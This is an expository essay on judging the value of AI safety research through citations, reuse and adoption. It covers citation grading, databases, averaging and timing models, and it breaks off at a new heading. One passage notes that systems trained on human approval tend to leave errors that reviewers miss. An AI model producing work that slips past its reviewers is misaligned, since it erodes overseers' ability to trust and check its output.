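# Citations and later use as delayed evidence of the value of AI safety research

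## Why later use is taken as evidence of value

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One branch, alignment research, looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Another, interpretability research, tries to work out from the numbers inside a trained model how the model arrives at its outputs. Companies, governments and charities fund both. Eventually, people such as a grant officer deciding on a renewal or a research lead choosing what a team should build on next have to judge whether the research produced anything of value.

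Someone judging AI safety research usually has no ground truth, meaning an independent correct answer to check a result against. For example, a team might report that it has found the part of a language model that plans ahead, or a philosopher might argue that very capable systems will resist shutdown. No list of right answers exists for either claim, so people look at whether others later cited the work, built on it, put it into practice or dropped it.

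Uptake is any later use of a research result by others, from a passing citation to adoption in a company's working practice. Adoption, a narrower term, means using a method or finding to build, test or monitor real AI systems, rather than mentioning it in papers. Both are proxies, meaning easily measured things that stand in for something hard to measure. Both are also lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure has changed, as unemployment may start to fall only some time after an economy has begun to recover.

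The field is young, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) traces its missing ground truth to the subject itself. Everyone wants to know whether a powerful system will do harm once people rely on it, and nobody can safely find out by letting it try. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how far the results carry over to the powerful system, and reasonable experts disagree about that. Success is easier to measure in other parts of machine learning. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* points out that people who design model architectures know they want lower perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text) and can measure whether they got it.

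Alignment is often called a preparadigmatic field, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on the main problems, the methods or what counts as a solution. Two competent reviewers of the same alignment paper may each think the other is applying the wrong standard.

### Four meanings of "value"

Some of the disagreement is only about what "valuable" means. A person who calls a piece of safety research valuable may mean that the result is true, that it is useful to other researchers, that it changed what people did, or that it reduced the risk of harm. The same research can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

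In a hypothetical case, a team trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and reports that it detects when the model is lying. The team also releases the software it wrote to record that activity. Over the next two years, sixty papers use the software, several of them very good. An AI company runs the probe on its main product and trusts it enough to stop paying staff to read a sample of conversations. Then someone shows that the probe responds to hesitant wording and misses any lie told confidently.

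The finding was false, but the work greatly helped other researchers, who needed the software and never depended on the claim about lying. It also changed practice at the company, and it probably raised the risk of harm, because the company replaced a check that worked with one that did not. Its record still looks very good, with sixty citations and an adoption. A correct warning that nobody read would have neither.

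Uptake is therefore fairly direct evidence of value in two of its four meanings. When other researchers reuse work, they are finding it useful, and when people adopt it, they change what they do. An evaluator has to infer the other two, truth and reduced risk, and the dispute over uptake is mostly about how reliable that inference is.

People who study research evaluation have argued over similar distinctions for decades. In 1973 Cole and Cole claimed that plain citation counts correlate highly with virtually every refined measure of quality. *Citations* (2016) contrasts this claim with the more cautious view of Martin and Irvine. In 1983 they distinguished a publication's impact (its actual influence on surrounding research at a given time), its importance (its influence on the advance of knowledge), and its quality (how well the research was done). They thought that citations reflect impact.

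Cole later defended citations more narrowly. In a 1992 passage quoted in *How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013), Cole wrote that citations are a satisfactory indicator as long as high-quality research means research that other scientists find useful in their current work. That is hard to dispute, but by the same definition the invented lie detector was high-quality research.

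Academics tend to define research quality by rigour, originality and significance rather than by citations, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). Significance covers a work's actual or likely value to scholarship or to society. Evaluators have also begun to count mentions of research outside universities, which *Distinguishing articles in questionable and non-questionable journals using quantitative indicators* (2024) describes as a proxy for both academic and societal value. Any reduction in risk from AI would have to fall under societal value, and counting mentions is far from measuring that reduction.

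### The case for uptake

The best argument is that researchers who use somebody else's result risk losing months of work if it is unsound. David Hull, a philosopher of science, emphasized this in *Why Scientists Behave Scientifically* (1996). He argues that scientists want credit, and that the form of credit that counts most is use by other scientists. They rarely test a result before using it, since that would slow science too much. But when their own work starts to go wrong, they look for the cause, and citations help them trace the error to whoever introduced it. They also get little credit for repeating an experiment and much more for exposing a mistake in one. If Hull is right, a result that many people have relied on for years has been through a long series of unplanned tests. Even selfish researchers will do this checking, because other people's errors damage their own careers.

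Hull's reasoning supports counting some kinds of later use as evidence of value far better than others. It applies to people who risked something by relying on the result. A passing citation takes one line of typing and may be there to attack the work.

The argument also requires that errors become apparent. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard, in *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic virtue?*, object that the credit system Hull admired also produced science's credibility crisis, in which many published findings failed when other teams repeated the studies. They cite evidence that citation counts do not distinguish the studies that held up from those that failed. Bowkis and colleagues say that self-correction works well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well in fields where they are not, such as psychology.

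Later use tests some kinds of safety research more directly than others. If an interpretability paper describes a way to change a model's behaviour by adjusting something inside it, the next user will probably find out within days whether it works, so heavy reuse is decent evidence that it does. An argument about how a superhuman system would reason can support a dozen further arguments without anyone noticing if it is wrong. Heavy reuse is therefore much weaker evidence that the argument is true, though it still shows that people found the idea worth considering in their own work.

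Another argument for using citations is that they pool the judgements of many researchers. *The Wisdom of Citing Scientists* (Bornmann and Marx, 2013) compares them to the guesses at an English livestock show that Francis Galton analysed in 1907. The median of 787 visitors' estimates of an ox's weight was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. A single reviewer may be biased or tired, whereas the many researchers who find a paper useful or pass over it each have their own reasons.

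Such pooling works only if the judgements are independent. Bornmann and Marx think most citations meet that condition, which is debatable in a small field where people read the same few sources and share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a system is safe but all assume the same theory of how models work. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails. Similarly, ten citations from researchers who all accept that theory are weaker evidence of value than ten independent citations.

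Citations are also an incomplete vote, as Bornmann and Marx concede. A citation doesn't show how useful a paper was, and there is no record of the people who read the paper and found it useless. A low count shows that a paper was of little use only if many people are known to have read it. Galton could check the crowd's estimate against a weighing scale, but evaluators of safety research have no comparable way to measure a paper's value.

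Expert opinion is the nearest substitute on a large scale. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared citation counts, adjusted for field and year, with expert scores for 87,739 journal articles in 34 subject areas. The scores were provisional ones from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, in which at least two specialists scored each article for originality, significance and rigour. The correlation was positive in every area, but it ranged from a very weak 0.1 to a substantial 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study found no citation level in any field above which every article was excellent.

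The assessors relied on their own judgment, and each had about 370 outputs to assess in roughly a year, so some of the mismatch between their scores and the citation counts may be their error. Even close agreement with experts would not show that citations measure quality correctly. Still, with a correlation of 0.5 or less, many poor papers could be highly cited and many good ones rarely cited.

Citations match expert judgement more closely for groups of papers than for single papers. Thelwall and colleagues review earlier studies that ranked university departments by average expert score and by average citations, and found correlations as high as 0.9 in psychology and 0.8 in library and information science. Averaging cancels the accidents that raise or lower a single paper's count, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the papers share, such as being on a fashionable topic. The citation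 record of a programme with fifty papers therefore deserves more weight from a funder than the record of any one of them, provided the programme is compared with others on similar topics.

Later use also has the advantage of hindsight. A reviewer on publication day has to guess whether a method will work on larger models or whether someone will find a flaw in it, but two years later much of this is known. The forum LessWrong, where much alignment research first appears, runs a yearly review based on this idea. Its members nominate, review and vote on posts that are one to two years old, after the initial excitement has faded and flaws have had time to surface. Reviewers ask whether a post still affects their thinking or actions and whether later work refuted it, which is a much more thorough test than a citation count.

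Some funders pay on the same principle. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2021 that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than to predict what will be useful. *Retroactive Funding* (Owocki, 2026) reports that the blockchain project Optimism has since allocated more than 60 million of its tokens to work that had already proved useful, although evaluation quality remains an unsolved problem.

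Hindsight is useful only to the extent that new evidence has emerged in the meantime. Two years of use will show whether a piece of software runs, but may show very little about whether an argument about systems that do not yet exist is correct. In that case, the later judgment is another opinion from people who have had longer to get used to the idea.

Some people who assess AI safety organisations make similar arguments. They consider citations a good proxy for a paper's impact, arguing that counts are easy to obtain and show whether the wider machine learning community has engaged with the work.

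There are three general reasons to doubt later use as evidence of value. It comes late, often after the decision it was supposed to inform. People also use work that is already popular, whatever its merits. And once researchers benefit from having their work used, they can manufacture signs of use. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a stake in the score.

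### Why the question has become pressing

Evaluators who distrusted citations could always ask a good researcher to read the paper, but AI systems now produce safety research faster than such researchers can read it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to counter ten known failures of language models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents produced far more methods than a person could have checked by rerunning them. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

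Chen and colleagues could still rank the methods because they had chosen failings that public benchmarks (standard, scored tests) already measured. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks, so human readers have to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues expect those readers to do worse as the volume of research grows. Reviewers under pressure read quickly and miss more. Developers also train AI systems partly on human approval, so the errors that remain in the systems' work will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice.

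Expert review thus becomes scarcer and less dependable as the number of results grows, and later use starts to look like the obvious fallback, though a slow one. Most of the agents' runs lasted at most 48 hours, and nobody can learn in that time whether other researchers can build on the results.

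## Recording and counting the uses of a result

Evaluators need to record later uses of a result in a form that allows comparison. Each entry covers one user of one result. The user may be a paper, a software project or a company, and it gets one entry however often it mentions the result. The evaluator notes the date, what the user did with the result, whether the result held up, and whether any of the result's original authors took part. Evaluators count the entries after recording these details, because a total of sixty can mean sixty passing mentions, or forty mentions and twenty experiments, and the second record is much better evidence of value.

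### A scale of uses

Uses differ mainly in how much the user would lose if the result were wrong. Hull argues that later use is worth counting because of this risk. The scale below has six grades, with examples based on the hypothetical lie-detecting probe.

| Grade | What the user did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention | Named the result as related work | A survey lists the probe among ways to detect deception |
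| Comparison | Set a new result beside the old one | A paper on a rival detector reports how both scored on the same test |
| Use of the method or data | Took it over unchanged | A team runs the probe on a different model |
| Extension | Altered it or added to it | A team retrains the probe to catch flattery |
| Independent reimplementation | Rebuilt it without the authors' code and checked the finding | Another laboratory writes its own probe and tests it on new models |
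| Reliance in a real system | Let a decision about a working AI system depend on it | A company monitors its product with the probe |

The lower four grades have a long history in the study of citations. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, sorted 465 citations between computational linguistics papers into related work, comparison, use and extension. They called use and extension important, and the other two incidental. Only 14.6% of the citations were important. Two experts separately labelled a subset and agreed on the exact grade 83.6% of the time, and on important versus incidental 93.9% of the time. Careful readers can therefore grade citations fairly reliably, and most disagreements are between neighbouring grades.

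The top two grades need separate entries because citing sentences often don't reveal them. Independent reimplementation tests most directly whether a finding is true, since a bug in the original code does not carry over to code someone else writes. Reliance in a real system is adoption, and tracing it usually requires records other than citing sentences.

The order is only approximate. A comparison that runs a method on ten models may test it more thoroughly than a "use" that runs it once. The scale also favours some kinds of work. Nobody can download a philosophical argument about shutdown, and a company can rely on it only loosely, so an evaluator who compares arguments with software by their share of high grades will nearly always prefer the software.

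A fixed discount on citation counts cannot reliably replace grading, because the share of citations that reflect influence or use depends on what is being cited. The review *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) covers studies in which roughly 15% of citations or fewer were influential, which gives some support to dividing counts by about seven. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined half a million papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained AI systems that others adapt for their own purposes. It found that treating every citing paper as an adopter would overstate real adoption by 160%. For every 260 citing papers, then, 100 ran or customised a model, or nearly two in five. This share is higher because models are tools, and people cite tools partly because they have used them.

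### Letting software assign the grades

Reading every citing sentence is feasible for a paper with sixty citations, but not for a programme with thousands. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for scientific papers, marks some citations as "highly influential", using a method developed from Valenzuela and colleagues' work. Their program counted how often the citing paper mentioned the cited one, and checked which sections the mentions were in and whether phrases such as "we used" appeared nearby. A mention in the methods section suggests that the citing paper used the result, while a mention only in the related-work section suggests a courtesy citation. Semantic Scholar's page *Our Product* still describes a machine-learning model that weighs the number of citations and the text around them.

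The 2015 program found 90% of the important citations, and 65% of those it flagged were important. In a batch of 1,000 citations with 146 important ones, it would flag about 200, of which some 70 would be incidental, and it would miss about 15. The flags are useful for deciding what to read first, but counting them would overstate the number of real uses by more than a third. Semantic Scholar has had years to improve on this. *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024) found that somewhat fewer than 15% of computer science citations carried Semantic Scholar's "influential" label. That is a lower share than in the example above, but a lower share doesn't by itself show better accuracy.

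The original program also treated a shared author as evidence that a citation was important, on the reasonable assumption that people extend their own work. This makes sense for tracing how an idea developed, but it is a problem for judging whether outsiders found the idea useful, because a team that keeps building on its own work will collect influential citations. An evaluator should count self-citations separately.

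The commercial service scite sorts citations differently, into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, tested it on reviews in pharmacy that had cited retracted papers. Scite classified 98 citations, 2 as supporting, 96 as mentioning and none as contrasting. The three librarians classified 42 of the same citations as supporting, 39 as mentioning and 17 as contrasting.

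In *Reply to Bakker et al*, Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) objected that the test used the wrong definitions. They work for the company that owns scite and hold shares in it, but they have a point. Bakker and colleagues called a citation supporting if a review included the retracted paper without criticism, and contrasting if it noted the retraction or raised concerns. Under scite's definitions, the citing authors must offer their own evidence or argument for or against the claim. Rife and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls the 1998 paper linking vaccines to autism "now-discredited". Scite classifies that citation as mentioning because the sentence adds no new evidence.

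The objection largely invalidates the accuracy figures, but an evaluator who filters for contrasting citations to learn whether a result has failed will still miss every author who merely reports that it has. Coverage is also a problem under any definition. Of the 313 references whose cited paper was in scite, the service lacked 31% of the citations and had not classified another 38% because it could not access the full text.

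General-purpose language models can do the grading too. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested twelve small and medium-sized open models without training them for the task. The best model's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect) was about 78 with three categories and about 65 with six. Larger current models presumably do better, but finer scales will still be harder for both people and models to apply.

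A fairly accurate model can still badly miscount rare labels, because errors in a large group can add many false cases to a small one. Trişović and colleagues' model read three sentences around each citation and labelled it as background, use or customisation. Its uncorrected labels overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124%. In 2024 about 0.3% of all publications customised a foundation model, while another 3.6% used one unchanged or only mentioned it. If 5% of that larger group were mislabelled as customisation, the measured share of publications that customised a model would be 0.48%, which is 60% too high.

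Errors also accumulate within a paper. The team gave each paper the highest grade that any of its sentences received, so every extra sentence adds another chance of a false positive. At their measured error rate of 4.6% per background sentence, and if errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences has a 38% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter. Trišović and colleagues corrected for this by checking samples by hand. In safety research, extensions and reimplementations are few and matter most, so an evaluator can read every citation that the software places in the upper grades, plus a random sample of the rest to see what it missed.

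### Critical citations

A critical citation adds one to a paper's total, just as a favourable one does, so the hypothetical probe's paper would go from sixty citations to sixty-one if somebody showed that the probe misses confident lies. Koloveas and colleagues say that critical citations should generally not count towards a paper's impact. Deleting them from the record, however, would lose some of its best information, because a refutation is one of the few later uses that bears directly on whether the result is true.

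It is better to record the verdict separately from the grade. When an independent reimplementation fails, the evaluator needs to know both that it was independent and that it failed. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reprints a 1975 scheme by Chubin and Moitra that also separates citations that correct part of a paper from those that reject it completely. That distinction is worth keeping in a young field, where a partial correction may mean that a claim was specific enough for somebody to improve it.

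The measured rate of criticism depends heavily on how criticism is defined. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the citing sentences in 1,746 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2025. They found that 21% were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. scite reports that contrasting citations average 0.8% across its database. The two counts cover different subjects, but they also rest on different definitions of "contrasting". Liu and colleagues include any baseline that the new paper improves on, and improving on a method does not refute it, so the share of citations that refute the cited work is far below 19%.

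Lamers et al. (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, compiled phrases that signal real disagreement, checked by hand that they worked, and searched more than four million publications for them. The same method works for a single paper. Searching the sentences that cite it for words like "fails", "contrary" and "replicate" takes minutes and often finds the few that matter.

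Criticism in citations may also be getting harder to detect. Liu and colleagues hid each citing sentence and asked six language models to write a replacement from the sentences on either side. Only 11% to 17% of the models' sentences were contrasting. Where the human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one between 12.5% and 31% of the time. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the models had to guess what the author thought of the cited work, whereas a researcher drafting with an AI assistant could tell it. Still, if more authors let models write their related-work sections, a fall in the share of critical citations may reflect the use of models rather than an improvement in the cited work.

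### Where the counts come from

The same paper can have noticeably different citation counts in different databases. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks like a scholarly document, including theses and preprints (papers posted before peer review). It tends to give the highest count, which includes some duplicates, and it doesn't offer bulk downloads of its records. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex (a free catalogue run by a non-profit) do, which makes their counts easier for others to check.

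Open data is also incomplete. Trišović and colleagues note that Semantic Scholar covers mainly English-language work and updates with a lag, so its total for 2024 was still below its total for 2023 when they wrote. At one stage, 62% of the open-access papers they requested seemed to have no usable reference data, because a software fault sporadically dropped data, but only from requests for 200 or more papers at a time. An evaluator who treated the missing data as zeros would have concluded that many papers had no influence. Liu and colleagues used another database, Dimensions, where they could match 86.7% of the references in their conference papers to a record, and dropped the rest.

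A comparison should therefore take all its counts from the same source on the same day, and researchers should check any suspicious count of zero with a manual search, though none of this makes one database the right one.

Citation databases miss more uses of safety research than of work in most fields, because so much safety research first appears as forum posts or pages on company websites. Databases usually link a reference to its target through a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article, or through the title if there is no DOI. A forum post normally has no DOI and often has no database entry to match, so databases then don't count the papers that cite it. Forum posts that build on a paper don't add to its citation total either. Conceptual alignment work, which people discuss largely on forums, will therefore look less used than it is. To find the missing uses,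 someone has to do the tedious work of searching for the title and web address and following the links that the forum lists.

Arcadia Science, a biology company that publishes outside journals, describes how it tracks the use of its work in *How can we measure and communicate the impact of science?* (2024). It records page views, downloads and comments, as well as how often people copy its code or carry out its laboratory protocols. In 2024 it was also planning to count the changes people propose to its code. The company thinks page views measure reach but reveal little about the science, and it finds citations too slow for its pace of work.

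For safety research, code is the richest of these sources. A software project usually lists the packages it needs to run, and each listing is a real use of the package, because the project breaks if the package does. Download counts are much weaker evidence. Automated testing systems may download a package again every time a programmer changes a line, so one busy team can generate thousands of downloads. A correction proposed by a stranger is stronger evidence than many downloads, since the stranger must have read the code and cared whether it worked.

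Public code doesn't show what happens inside companies. Like the invented probe's sixty citations, it also shows that a result is useful without showing that it is true, so the record should name the part that people used.

### Why averages mislead

Citation counts are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few papers receive a very large share of all citations and most receive very few. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on bias in AI systems and took their citation counts from OpenAlex. The median was 9 citations and the mean was 93.5.

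This happens because researchers find papers in the reference lists of other papers, so each citation makes another more likely and early differences compound. This effect, called cumulative advantage, makes the mean sensitive to a few extreme cases. One paper with 10,000 citations would by itself raise the average of a 692-paper collection by more than 14 citations.

Analysts usually take logarithms of citation counts so that one very highly cited paper doesn't dominate the average. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 citations to 100 is as large as the step from 100 to 1,000. Zero has no logarithm, so analysts commonly add one to each count first. For example, five papers with 2, 5, 9, 20 and 900 citations have an ordinary mean of 187, which is not close to any of the five counts. Averaging the logarithms of the counts plus one, and then converting back, gives about 19. Liu and colleagues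 use geometric means, which also average logarithms, for the same reason.

A funder who believes that one important method justifies forty-nine forgettable papers learns almost nothing from a programme's median and a great deal from its best paper. A fair report gives the median or the logarithmic average and then discusses the few most-used results individually. The sentences that cite those results are also the most worth reading.

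### Comparing papers of different age and subject

Older papers have had more time to gather citations, and papers in large subjects have more researchers who might cite them. A normalised citation score adjusts for both by dividing a paper's citation count by the average for papers of the same subject and year, so a paper with an average count scores 1.

Suppose that paper A, on fairness in AI generally, appeared in 2021 and has 120 citations, while paper B, on fairness in graph-based methods (which learn from networks of connected items), appeared in 2024 and has 30. Shrestha and colleagues found a median of 13 citations for general fairness papers and 2.5 for graph-based ones. Paper A therefore has about 9 times the median for its subject and paper B has 12 times, so adjusting for subject alone puts B ahead. The next table also adjusts for age, using invented averages for each subject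 and year.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and year | General fairness, 2021 | Graph-based fairness, 2024 |
| Citations | 120 | 30 |
| Mean citations, same subject and year | 150 | 6 |
| Normalised citation score | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean of ln(1 + citations), same subject and year | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Normalised score using logarithms | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Percentile within subject and year | 78th | 97th |

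Paper B scores higher than paper A on all three adjusted measures, but paper A's standing depends on which one is used. Its ordinary normalised score is below average, although it has more citations than 78% of comparable papers. The heavy tail is again the cause, since a few famous papers from 2021 raise the mean to 150. In Shrestha and colleagues' whole collection, a paper with the median number of citations would score only 0.1 relative to the mean. Percentiles and logarithmic scores avoid this problem and are usually better for individual papers, though percentiles hide how far the most cited papers are ahead of the rest.

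Normalising also requires an evaluator to assign each paper to a subject. If paper B applies its graph method to language models, the evaluator might file it under language processing, where the median was 6. Its 30 citations are then 5 times the median, and paper A ranks higher again. Neither classification is wrong, so when a paper fits two subjects, it is safer to calculate both scores and check whether they lead to the same conclusion.

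Narrower groups make comparisons fairer, but they often have too few papers. The graph-based group had 38 papers over roughly a dozen years, or about three a year, which is too few to place a paper in the 97th percentile for its year. Many AI safety topics are about that small. For these, an evaluator may do better to pick ten or twenty comparable papers by hand before looking at their citation counts.

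### What the average safety article shows

The best-known citation figure for AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

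This is reasonable evidence that other researchers noticed the articles in ETO's collection as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety in the sense that most funders of alignment research have in mind. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal harmful side effects in the real world. This includes alignment, but also explainability, bias and resistance to misleading inputs. The definition excludes research agendas and makes papers that mainly reframe a problem less likely to qualify, so some of the typical output of a preparadigmatic field is missing. ETO says that the definition is broad by design and that its figures are estimates. A machine-learning model selected the articles, and it sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

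The gap of 12 citations is also a difference between two means. Across 45,000 articles, it amounts to about 540,000 extra citations, which could all come from 540 papers, or 1.2% of the collection, with a thousand extra citations each. The typical safety article might then have no more citations than the typical AI article, or even fewer. ETO's averages also do not adjust for age or subject, although it does account for age when identifying top-cited work, by taking the top 10% within each publication year.

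The average of 28 citations is therefore a poor standard for judging a single paper. An interpretability paper from 2023 with 20 citations is below that average but may still have more citations than most safety papers from its year. To judge the paper, an evaluator needs to compare its citation count with those of other interpretability papers from 2023 and read how the 20 citing papers used the result.

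## How long the evidence takes to arrive

A safety paper with no citations after six months may be worthless, or the people who will use it may still be running their experiments. To judge which is more likely, an evaluator needs to know how long it normally takes for a paper's use to appear in the record.

Before a citation is counted, someone has to read the paper, do follow-up work, write it up and publish it. Then a database has to list the new paper and match its references to the old one. A company may adopt a method the week it appears or years later, and it may never publish anything that cites the paper.

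If another team reads the paper on the hypothetical lie-detecting probe in the first month, spends five months testing the probe on a different model, and takes two more to write a preprint, the first serious test becomes public in month eight. A database that lists preprints might show the citation in month nine, while one that lists only conference versions might not show it until month fifteen or later. The 48-hour runs in Chen and colleagues' work suggest that AI agents can sometimes cut the five months of experiments to days, but people still have to notice the paper and the database still has to add the citation.

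Medical researchers have measured some of these steps. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research, one of which followed AIDS trials run between 1986 and 1996. The median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. Researchers then took a median of 1.4 years to submit a first manuscript, and publication took another 0.8 years, so nearly half of the delay came after the trial had finished. Preprints remove most of the last step, but they don't shorten the time researchers take to write the manuscript.

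Unfavourable results tend to take longest to appear. Morris and colleagues discuss an earlier review in which clinical trials with negative or null results took six to eight years, compared with four to five for those with positive results. If the same happens in AI safety, a result's early record will look better than its later one. After two years, an evaluator may find several successful extensions of the probe but miss a failed reimplementation that has not yet been written up.

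### A formula for citations over time

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, derived a formula for how a paper's citations build up. It rests on three assumptions: well-cited papers attract further citations (cumulative advantage), every paper's novelty eventually fades, and some papers provoke a stronger response than others. The formula is

c(t) = m[exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

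where

- c(t) is the paper's total citations at time t after publication, with t in days here;
- m is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30 throughout because the choice made little difference;
- λ (lambda) is the paper's relative fitness, meaning how strongly other researchers respond to it compared with other papers;
- μ (mu) sets how soon the citations come, with a larger μ meaning a slower paper;
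- σ (sigma) sets how widely the citations spread out over time;
- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when its input is zero;
- ln is the natural logarithm, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total approaches m(e^λ − 1). λ alone therefore determines how many citations the paper eventually gets, while μ and σ affect only when they arrive. Analysts estimate λ from the citations themselves, so it describes the response to a paper and can't serve as a separate check on its quality.

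Suppose that λ = 1, μ = 7 and σ = 1. The eventual total is 30 × (e − 1), or about 51.5 citations. After one year, ln 365 is 5.90, so the input to Φ is −1.10 and Φ is 0.136. The paper then has 30 × (e^0.136 − 1) = 4.4 citations, about 8.5% of its eventual total. The same calculation for later years gives:

| Years after publication | Citations so far | Share of eventual total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 8.5% |
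| 2 | 12.2 | 24% |
| 3 | 19.4 | 38% |
| 5 | 30.1 | 58% |
| 10 | 42.7 | 83% |

Small changes in μ greatly change the early count. With μ = 6, the same paper would have 32 citations after two years, and with μ = 8 it would have between two and three. All three versions end at 51.5. A paper with 12 citations after two years may end up with about 18 in total if μ = 6, or about 166 if μ = 7.5. To tell a minor paper from a slow one, an evaluator needs some idea of how quickly papers of that kind gather citations.

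Wang, Song and Barabási saw both effects in real papers. Papers with a similar λ from three very different journals had different citation counts in the first few years, but the counts had largely converged by year 20. Among papers with equal counts at year two, the counts later diverged. Using only the first five years of citations to physics papers from the 1960s, the formula forecast a range that contained the true count 25 years later for 93.5% of the papers.

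The formula does much worse on papers that gather citations slowly, which are the ones an evaluator would most like to find. In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) followed 4,669 physics papers published from 1960 to 1968 for 50 years each and grouped them by the shape of their citation histories. Papers in the slowest group received only about 7% of their 50-year citations in the first two years, when their counts were much like those of other papers. Yet a paper in that group had about a 60% chance of finishing among the most cited tenth of the sample. Even with ten years of data, the formula's predictions of the slow group's final counts were off by about 40% on average.

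Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are not useful for evaluation, but their data don't support a claim that broad. They included only papers with at least 10 citations in the first five years, about a fifth of what the journals published, so they can't say whether a paper that nobody cites early is likely to remain uncited. By their figures, the slow group also supplied only about half of the most cited tenth, and the rest had gathered their citations sooner. The study still suggests that it is hard to pick the eventual leaders from a set of papers that have all had a respectable start.

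### How fast AI papers gather citations

Citations come faster in AI than they used to. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. Among the most cited fifth, the average time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 800 between 2010 and 2019, and in computer vision it fell from 1,100 to 400. Among all papers that reached 25 citations, the time to do so fell from about 1,150 days to 700 between 2000 and 2024.

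In astronomy, by comparison, *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (Fujiwara, 2025) found that citations rise for about two to four years after publication and approach saturation only after 10 to 12 years.

The AI figures probably exaggerate the change. They cover only papers that reached 100 citations, and a paper from 2010 has had nine more years to do so than one from 2019. Slow papers from recent years are more likely to be missing, which lowers the recent average. The field has also grown a lot, and if twice as many people write papers, a paper can reach 100 citations sooner without anyone having read it sooner or tested it more carefully. Many papers also now circulate as preprints for months before the conference, so part of the wait comes before the official publication date.

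Even at face value, the 800-day average is more than two years, and it covers only the most successful papers. A typical safety paper may never reach 100 citations.

Li and colleagues suspect that the delay is so short in computer vision because standard benchmarks let other researchers reproduce results quickly. If they are right, the delay will vary widely within AI safety and be longest for arguments about future systems, which no benchmark can test yet.

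### When the model goes out of use first

Faster citation helps evaluators less than it could because the systems under study change quickly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used a model to produce their results. Use typically rises after release, peaks and then declines. The peak came 4 years after release for models from 2019, 2 years for those from 2022, and 18 months for those from 2023.

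The time models took to reach peak use fell by 27% with each later release year, and the period in which their use stayed above half its peak fell by 23%. At that rate, a model released three years after another stays in heavy use for less than half as long. Some of this pattern could be an artifact, because recent models have had less time to show a late peak. When Trišović required longer periods of observation, the shortening became only slightly weaker.

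These figures describe the use of models as research tools, so they don't directly measure the lifespan of safety papers. But many safety results concern one particular model. Suppose the lie-detecting probe works on a model released in 2023, and the paper comes out six months after the model. The first outside test comes eight months later, 14 months after the model's release. A second team that reads this test and spends another eight months building its own probe will publish at month 22, after use of the model has peaked. By then, many researchers will have moved to newer models and will see little reason to check a claim about the old one.

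The probe's citations then level off, and the count alone can't show why. People may have found that the probe misses confident lies, or it may have worked well and they stopped using the model it was built for. Reading the last few citing papers sometimes shows the reason. If it doesn't, somebody can rebuild the probe for a current model and test whether it still works. That would be worth doing anyway, because a company would want the probe for current models.

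Repeating the original experiment is harder if the model is closed, meaning that its developer offers access but does not release the model itself, because the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. Researchers can keep copies of open models indefinitely, so they can still check results on those models long after most people have stopped using them. A result that already holds on several models is also more likely to stay in use, since its value doesn't depend on any one of them.

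### Work that people recognise late

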